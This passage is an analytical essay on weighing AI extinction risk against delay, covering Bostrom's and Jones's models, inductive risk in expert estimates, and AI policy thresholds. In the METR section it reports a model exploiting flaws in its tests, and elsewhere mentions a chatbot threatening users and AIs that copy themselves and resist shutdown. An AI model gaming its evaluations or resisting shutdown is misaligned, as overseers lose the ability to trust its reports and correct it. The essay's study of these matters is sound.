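1. Extinction would destroy nearly all the value that the future could hold, so even a tiny reduction in its probability matters more than getting the benefits of technology a few years earlier.
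2. Delaying AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, which reduces the probability of extinction.
3. So we should delay AI, even though some people now alive will die waiting for its benefits.

This looks like utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Barnett objects that the first premise suits an asteroid better than an AI. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that killed humanity might go on to build their own civilisation across the galaxy. A utilitarian gives no species special weight, so she can count that future as lost only if she has some reason to think that AIs would have no conscious experience or would create less well-being than humans. Barnett finds that advocates of delay seldom argue for either claim, and suspects that more of them expect AIs to be conscious than not. He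 concludes that the standard case depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

Barnett accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But if the distant future is left out, the choice depends on what is best for people alive today, and he thinks most of them would gain from faster AI unless the risk of extinction is high. To him, speeding up seems the pragmatic choice for someone who puts that risk below about 15 per cent, though he agrees that delay would be rational for someone who puts it above about 50 per cent.

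One reply is that Barnett has the burden of proof the wrong way round, because it is also a strong claim that a civilisation of AIs would be worth as much as a human one, and he offers little evidence for it. He answers that nobody knows which would be better, so people should suspend judgement. But his argument works only if the two are almost exactly equal in expected value. If AIs would create 90 per cent as much value as the trillion future people in the table, extinction would still destroy the equivalent of 100 billion future lives. The break-even point would then be about 0.06 points, less than a tenth of the figure for living people alone. Someone who expected AIs to lead better lives than humans would get the opposite result, and might welcome the replacement.

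Other critics accept that they favour humanity and see nothing wrong with doing so. They would rather have a future with people in it than one in which AIs had killed everybody, and they say that humans can only judge the future by human values. Barnett asks whose values they mean, since his own differ from most people's. Even if his critics are right, he has identified a bridging premise that the standard case usually leaves out: that it matters whether the future belongs to humans. Most voters would probably accept this premise, but it can't be derived from any threat model.

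Part of the dispute is about facts. Barnett doubts that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. One critic thinks a well-timed five-year pause could easily halve it, because researchers would do so much more safety work. Even for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end all other deaths, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 3.8 percentage points. That person should support the pause if the risk is 10 per cent, because halving it removes 5 points, but oppose it if the risk is 4 per cent, because halving it removes only 2. Barnett suspects that he and the critic disagree mainly about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

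They also disagree about how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The same critic would accept a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which allows for the chance that a war or other shock during the delay leaves AI in worse hands. Without such shocks, the threshold would be 0.002 points. Barnett thinks the common-sense threshold is closer to 1 point, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The critic replies that people care much more about children growing up than about old people living longer. Public spending is weak evidence either way, since voters have never faced this choice directly.

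Another critic considers what would follow from a policy of delaying AI only if each year of delay removed at least 1 percentage point of risk. A society that accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have about a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

A defender of the rule can answer that people build superintelligence only once, so they would not repeat the gamble every year. They would wait as long as each year of delay removed enough risk, then launch. But the rule could still permit a very dangerous launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the rule allows a launch once the risk falls to 10 per cent, because another year would remove only 1 percentage point.

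### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest model, the choice is between building superintelligence at once and never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

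If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy above 40 years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that people would live 1,400 years if superintelligence didn't kill them. If they would live only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

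The same formula applies if *x* is the share of the population that dies, and critics have used this to attack the model. It implies that killing 97 per cent of humanity would be justified if it let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years, because the average would then be 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept this. Many people believe it is wrong to kill some people for the benefit of others, and a model that only averages years of life cannot represent this belief.

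Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. He sets the death rate during the wait at one person in 40 a year. His assumptions imply that people should launch once the chance of extinction falls to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and *p** is about 19 per cent. People who start with a 20 per cent risk should then wait about eight months.

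An annual death rate of one in 40 is more than three times the real one. It gives the right average life expectancy, but only by assuming that people are as likely to die in the next year as in any later one, when most deaths come in old age. With the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, *p** falls to about 6 per cent, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. But for short waits, Bostrom's model considerably overstates how many people would die during the delay.

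He then varies people's values. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of delay for many combinations, including these:

| Values | 20% risk, research removes 10% of it a year | 20% risk, research removes 50% a year | 50% risk, research removes 10% a year | 50% risk, research removes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | None |
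| Later years count less (3% discount rate) | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| As above, and life becomes twice as good | None | 1.9 years | 6.7 years | None |
| As above, with some risk aversion | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting gives a year of life less weight the further away it is. This reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight of dying soon, so people should wait longer. But if superintelligence would make life much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. Risk aversion favours longer waits. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

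The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want superintelligence sooner. A government that gave priority to the worst off would therefore favour a shorter delay. If 70 years is a full life and further years add little, the best delay is significantly longer, because an early launch would mainly endanger young people, who have yet to reach that age. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

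Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In one scenario, superintelligence is ten years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent. The best plan in that case is to speed up development as much as possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

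This is almost the opposite of the advice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which assumes that merely having a powerful system is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the AI can cause extinction only when somebody launches it.

Bostrom writes that his discussion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", partly because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he fears that politicians might take the paper literally as a guide. A reply in the paper's online discussion defends the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethics, and agrees that people also care about things the model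 omits, such as the world not ending.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes people 10 per cent richer for each year they use it, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The other main input is the value of a year of life, which Americans typically put at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption.

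Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a 10 per cent rise in consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. This holds until a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI.

When people should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. They should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have faced a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent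 a year, they should not use AI at all under either value of γ.

Jones's second model has a single risk that people run at the moment they adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, with and without a halving of the death rate:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
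| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter much more than money to risk-averse people. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich, people with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because money can raise their well-being only so far. But a medical advance that lowers the chance of dying offsets the chance of dying from AI. The model treats the risk of dying from AI and the risk of dying from other causes as equivalent, though Jones acknowledges that many people would not. To them, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than the death of 10 per cent of the population, so they would accept less risk from AI.

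In Jones's model, whether caring more about the future makes people more cautious depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate in the case where AI brings infinite wealth and γ is 2. If death rates stay the same, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many later generations would also enjoy the longer lives.

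That last result assumes that people must either adopt AI now or never adopt it. If they could make AI safer first, later generations could have longer lives without anyone taking a 91 per cent risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to allow a pause for safety work. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the results showed that pausing was best in some cases.

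Concern for the distant future does not justify delaying AGI for ever either, because other disasters could strike in the meantime. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), the best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

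### When the risk is high and delay works

Advocates of delay can reply that these differences in values don't matter if the risk is high enough and delay reduces it fast enough. When death is nearly certain, this is the dominance argument for a halt. The break-even figures show that people can agree at much lower levels of risk. A year's delay is worthwhile on all three sets of assumptions in the first table if it removes more than about 0.76 percentage points of risk, and on none of them if it removes less than 0.006 points. Between those two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100, the decision depends on whose lives count and on how many deaths AI would prevent.

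The lower the starting risk, the larger the share of it that research must remove in a year to pass the upper limit. That share is about 1.5 per cent if the starting risk is 50 per cent, about 8 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and nearly 40 per cent if it is 2 per cent.

Bostrom's results follow a similar pattern, even though his high death rate favours launching early. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than six years under all four sets of values in his table. With a 20 per cent risk that halves each year, it is about two years or slightly more under all four. The best delay varies much more when research makes slow progress. If research removes only 1 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, the best delay ranges from nothing to 29 years. A high risk is therefore not enough by itself to make different values lead to the same answer. When the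 risk is 80 per cent and research cannot reduce it, someone who values every year of life equally should launch at once, while someone who discounts later years at 3 per cent should never launch.

Even where delay removes a lot of risk, a few people would have reason to object. Someone who cared only about their own survival and had a one-in-ten chance of dying in the coming year would gain nothing from waiting a year to eliminate a 10 per cent risk from AI. People who agree to wait may still disagree about how long, because someone who gives great weight to future generations would keep waiting well after the others wanted to launch.

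There is wider agreement on measures that cost less than delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people already place on their own lives, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person. In most of the cases he considers, this could justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

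In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. An appeal to the distant future would go too far for a democratic government, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

One critic of the 1-point rule thinks that even people who followed it should support waiting about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. During that time, they could use AI systems at or slightly below the level of top human experts, under close control, to speed up safety research and perhaps prevent some of the deaths that the delay would otherwise cause. The critic thinks governments are unlikely to do that much, so people who disagree about future generations could support the same next steps. But the critic concedes that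 the rule would not support a pause as long as the one MIRI has in mind.

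## Is the threat analysis itself free of value judgements?

Bostrom and Jones take the chance of extinction as an input and combine it with different value judgements. This treats the probability as a fact for experts to supply and leaves the rest to politics. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether experts can supply such facts without making value judgements of their own, using vaccines and belt buckles as early examples.

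### Rudner and Jeffrey

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known argument against value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He starts from two premises that most scientists would grant, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses and that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

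Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and its seriousness depends on the consequences of each kind of error. It arises even in routine statistics. If no effect exists, a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent significance level still has a one-in-twenty chance of announcing one. The mathematics does not determine whether the threshold should be 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

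Rudner argued that the scientific method itself requires a value judgement, so even a perfectly impartial scientist would have to make one. He wondered how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves what probability they required. His argument differs from the familiar complaint that scientists have biases or choose their research topics for personal reasons. He thought defenders of value-free science could plausibly reply to that complaint by saying that such things lie outside the scientific method.

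Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. A laboratory can estimate the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on whether the vaccine is meant for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. A general scientific claim bears on a great many decisions, and the consequences of error differ between them, so the scientist has no single set of consequences to weigh.

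The same is true of tests on AI models. Suppose evaluators test whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer may use the result to decide whether to release the model, a government to decide whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and an insurer to set a premium. If the evaluators report only that the model is safe, they have chosen a standard of proof for all three. Jeffrey's view implies that they should report a probability and let each of the three apply its own standard.

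### How probable is probable enough?

The decision rule in Jeffrey's paper, which tells people to choose the action with the higher expected value, gives that standard an exact form. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real. Let *C* be the net cost of acting needlessly, and *H* the net loss from failing to act when action was needed. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected loss from not acting is *pH*. People should therefore act as if the threat is real when

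*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The threshold is 10 per cent if *H* is nine times *C*, and 1 per cent if *H* is 99 times *C*. A minister who accepts a probability of 5 per cent should therefore wait in the first case and act in the second. This is the earlier comparison between the gain from superintelligence and the loss from extinction, where *C* is the forgone gain and *H* is the loss.

*H* is the damage the action would prevent minus the cost of the action, not the total damage of the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage and a policy costs 5 units whether or not the threat is real. If the policy would prevent all of the damage, *H* is 95 and the threshold is 5 per cent. If it would prevent only half, *H* is 45 and the threshold is 10 per cent. If it would make the catastrophe worse, *H* is negative and the policy isn't justified, however likely the threat is. The threshold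 therefore depends on how well a policy works as well as on what people value.

Jeffrey's division of labour now looks attractive. AI experts estimate *p*, policy experts estimate what each measure would achieve, and citizens or their representatives decide how much the costs and losses matter.

### Does reporting a probability avoid the problem?

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is *p* has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. Accepting this second hypothesis also requires a value judgement.

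This does not quite follow, because a person can be 5 per cent confident that it will rain without accepting any further claim about her own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but rebuilds it around the difference between private and public decisions. Announcing a figure to a government is an action, and it can do harm if the figure is wrong. Advisers also have to express their beliefs in a form their audience can use, often a short scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When the evidence sits on the border between two categories, the adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse.

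The philosopher Heather Douglas argues, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and elsewhere, that value judgements enter research long before scientists state a conclusion. On her account, scientists face inductive risk when they choose a method, classify unclear observations and pick a model to fit the data. Any of these choices can be mistaken, and a mistake will push the result towards either a false alarm or false reassurance. Her best-known example concerns slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin. Pathologists disagreed about which slides showed cancer, so the estimated danger of dioxin depended partly on how they settled the borderline cases. An official who later saw only a single probability would not have known about those decisions.

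Douglas also argues that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A pathologist may classify a borderline slide as cancerous because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but she should not classify a plainly healthy slide that way because she wants the chemical being tested banned. Without this limit, anyone could dismiss an unwelcome estimate of AI risk as politics, on the grounds that all estimates involve values.

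A follower of Jeffrey could answer that pathologists should report the doubtful slides as probabilities too, and carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. Good analysts often do this, but they cannot do it for every choice, especially the ones they do not notice, and at some point they have to treat something as settled. Reporting probabilities therefore reduces the value judgements that experts make for everyone else but does not eliminate them.

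### When an AI model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests how capable AI models are, faced a problem like that of the doubtful slides. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. It reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating.

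An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 30, and exploits a flaw in the test in the other 30. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent. If they drop those attempts, it is 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. If they count cheating as success, it is 70 per cent. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first scoring method and within it under the other two.

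How to score cheating is a largely technical choice once the evaluators have settled what they want to know, but deciding what is worth knowing is a value judgement. A company that wants to hire out the model to write software has good reason to count cheating as failure, because its customers need working software. A government worried about loss of control might score it differently, because a model that finds and exploits a hole in its test has shown an ability that could help it escape monitoring. Counting that as failure would make the model look less dangerous.

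Some inductive risk would remain even then, because evaluators cannot always tell whether a model cheated or found a legitimate shortcut. Giving three readings is roughly what Jeffrey would advise, since it leaves the choice to the people who use the figures. But if a law or a company's rules require action above a certain time horizon, somebody must still pick one reading.

### Are there AI risk probabilities to report?

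Jeffrey's proposal assumes that experts have probabilities worth reporting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny this for AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a reference class of similar past events, such as the car accidents insurers use to set premiums, or a precise model of how the outcome arises, such as the rules and deck of cards in poker. In their view, AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude.

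People who want to quantify AI risk concede much of this. Jackson and colleagues note that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers to use "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, although experts have not agreed on what those are. Catastrophic-risk analysts have become better at writing scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them. Jackson and colleagues describe one framework in which assessors place each risk in a band, rather than giving an exact figure, and write down the assumptions behind it.

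When forecasters disagree, the seemingly technical choice of how to average their estimates can also decide whether an official should act. Suppose half of an official's advisers put the risk at 10 per cent and half at 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, while the geometric mean, also a reasonable way to combine such widely differing figures, is 1 per cent. If *H* is 49 times *C*, the threshold for action is 2 per cent, so the official should act if they use the ordinary average but not if they use the geometric mean.

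The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to estimate also favours a policy. A government that does nothing about a threat behaves as though *p* were below *C*/(*C* + *H*). If it agrees that *H* is 99 times *C*, it is treating the probability as less than 1 per cent, even if no official has estimated it. Saying that the probability is unknowable then has the same effect as saying it is low, except that nobody has to defend a low estimate.

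This is a good reply to someone who recommends waiting for better numbers. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend a good deal of action, mainly measures that should help under many different assumptions. They also doubt that anyone knows *C* and *H*. They argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI, and that some restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely. If even the sign of *H* is uncertain, inaction may reflect doubt about the remedy rather than a low estimate of the danger.

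Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have not tried to quantify any probabilities, yet they describe their picture of AI's gradual spread as the "median outcome". Taken literally, that implies roughly even odds that events will move faster than they describe. They could fairly say that such a rough judgement is easier to defend than a claim that the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent.

Rough judgement may be enough for many decisions. A minister who needs to know only whether the risk exceeds 1 per cent can ignore a dispute among forecasters over whether it is 5 or 30 per cent. The figures' unreliability matters when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they often do with AI.

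### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get better figures by consulting 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people.

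For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards specific to AI, and again on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks:

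| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new safeguards were introduced. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

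These numbers depend heavily on what the study counts as catastrophic. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. The experts' average estimate of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities does not separate the probability of mass death from that of expensive accidents.

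Putting a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion is a value judgement. If this were an exchange rate, it would price a life at $100,000. On Jones's figures, that is less than half of what Americans typically pay for one extra year of life. Saeri and colleagues did not intend it as an exchange rate, and they acknowledge that their levels may not match across different types of harm, but they still had to choose a threshold for each. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, partly because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that each year. If they had kept the lower threshold, the same experts with the same beliefs would presumably have reported higher probabilities of catastrophe.

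The experts may also be poorly calibrated. They specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who are worried about AI may also be more likely to take part in the study. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though for a far worse event, one that kills about 800 million people. Even that range is wide enough that the decision could depend on which estimate is used. If *H* is 999 times *C*, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, which falls inside the range.

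Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent "a descriptive reference level" for comparing risks and deny that it is an objective threshold. Later in the same paper they write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable", and that their findings "point toward urgent, concrete action rather than further delay". That recommendation needs premises that the study does not supply, since they say they did not ask which safeguards would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. The "pragmatic" scenario cannot supply these premises either, because it describes the safeguards as cost-effective from the start, and different experts probably had different safeguards in mind.

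The study is still useful. If a risk has a 20 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic, a measure is worth taking whenever *H* is more than four times *C*. If the experts' figure is ten times too high, the chance is 2 per cent and *H* must be more than 49 times *C*. Some measures against AI catastrophe, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, impose so little burden that they might pass even the stricter test. A long halt might pass the first test and fail the second, depending on how great a burden people think it would be.

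### How much evidence should a law require?

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is largely about inductive risk, although the participants seldom put it that way. In the 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They also wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older technology. The same year, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science.

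Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

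Researchers' choice of topics also matters, because policymakers will have no evidence of a threat that nobody studies. Rudner was willing to treat that choice as outside the scientific method, and for his purpose it may be, but it still affects the evidence policymakers have. Casper and colleagues cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found values related to the performance of AI systems far more often than values related to users' rights and ethics. They suspect that a field with these priorities will produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

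Casper and colleagues also warn that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades urging governments to wait for more research. They complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list, though it later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

In the formula, a high evidentiary standard is a high threshold for *p*. That is reasonable where *C* is large, and "highly committal" policies do lose more if they prove needless. But the slogan leaves out *H*. A policy that would lose 10 units if needless requires a probability of 50 per cent when failing to act would lose 10 units, but only 1 per cent when failing to act would lose 990. A standard that stays equally high however severe the harm will therefore be too high for the worst threats.

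Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, and requiring a nutrition label is procedural. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The worst they expect from a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. If *C* is a thousandth of *H*, a probability of about 0.1 per cent is enough.

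Developers might object that paperwork accumulates, and that governments will use what they learn to justify heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that disclosure is much less burdensome than substantive rules, and that large developers have already promised to do much of it voluntarily. They think that if disclosure leads to stricter laws, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. This answer relies on lawmakers interpreting the information sensibly, which advocates of evidence-based policy might be less willing to assume.

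The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Advocates of evidence-based policy have since recommended many of the same measures, such as testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers. They have also warned that industries misuse calls for evidence to delay regulation. The remaining hard cases are costly restrictions meant to address threats that are severe but poorly understood.

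### Can experts assess while politicians decide?

In 1983, the US National Research Council addressed the general problem in a report on how federal agencies should regulate toxic chemicals and other hazards. It advised agencies to distinguish risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The Council did not recommend putting the two activities in separate organisations or claim that assessment was free of judgement, though many people remember the report as calling for a strict separation of science and politics. Assessors often had to estimate the danger of small doses to people from the effects of large doses on animals, and the evidence alone did not determine how to do this. The Council wanted agencies to write guidelines for such choices in advance, so that nobody could adjust the choices to suit a particular chemical.

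In 1996 the Council revised this account in *Understanding Risk*. A scientifically excellent assessment can still be useless to decision-makers if it answers a question they did not ask. The Council therefore recommended that officials and affected citizens help frame the problem from the beginning, and that analysis and public deliberation inform each other throughout.

The International AI Safety Report mostly follows the 1983 model, as it makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary or ineffective and waiting may leave society exposed. Those are the two errors in the formula, and the report does not say which is worse. This restraint probably helps experts with very different politics, nominated by many different governments, to agree on a text. But writing the report still involves deciding how to categorise risks and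 when evidence is good enough to include. The second decision takes a lot of judgement because the report does not rely on peer review alone.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, conclude that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible because every analyst chooses what to measure, how to weight it and how to present it. They recommend making those choices visible. Their tool for comparing AI bills scores how strongly each bill emphasises five goals, including national security and civil rights, and they publish the scoring rules so that users can disagree with them. Rudner (1953) similarly wrote that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. This approach is limited because analysts can disclose only the choices they have noticed.

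The 1996 approach might catch some of the others. If officials had said they needed to plan for mass casualties, Saeri and colleagues could have asked the experts separately about a million deaths and about $100 billion in losses. The experts would have had to answer more questions, but nobody would have had to guess what the averages meant. Likewise, a regulator could tell an organisation such as METR which decision a measurement is for before anyone chooses how to score cheating.

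Bringing officials in earlier is risky because a government that wants to build AI quickly, or to be seen restraining it, may pressure experts to produce a number that suits it. Douglas's limit on the role of values offers some protection. Under it, an official may ask evaluators to count doubtful cases as successes because missing a dangerous ability would be worse than a false alarm, but may not dictate the model's score.

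## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A regulator who tells METR what a measurement is for must still decide which result would be too dangerous. Many AI developers try to decide this before anyone takes the measurement, by setting a threshold and promising a specific response if a model crosses it. Deciding early helps because it is harder to think clearly about risk once a model is finished and competitors are close behind. Thresholds also seem to come closest to a policy derived from a threat model, since the response then depends only on a test result.

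But whoever sets the threshold has already decided how much danger to accept.

### Risk and capability

Engineers usually set limits on risk, such as a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people. AI developers mostly set limits on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to break into a well-protected computer without human help.

Capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company can test a model's hacking skills before releasing it. To estimate the chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster, the company would also have to know how many people want to, what other tools they have, and how often safeguards would stop them. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends setting limits on both risk and capabilities. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable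 and use that to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. It would then rely mainly on capability tests to decide whether to release a model, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

OpenAI skips the first step, at least in public. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it presents a "meaningful risk" of an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no probability at which the risk of such harm becomes meaningful.

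Relying on tests also affects which dangers have thresholds. OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that evaluators can measure them. In 2025, it had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It put AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown in a separate research category, partly because it thought the threat models were not yet mature enough.

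### What nuclear regulators allow

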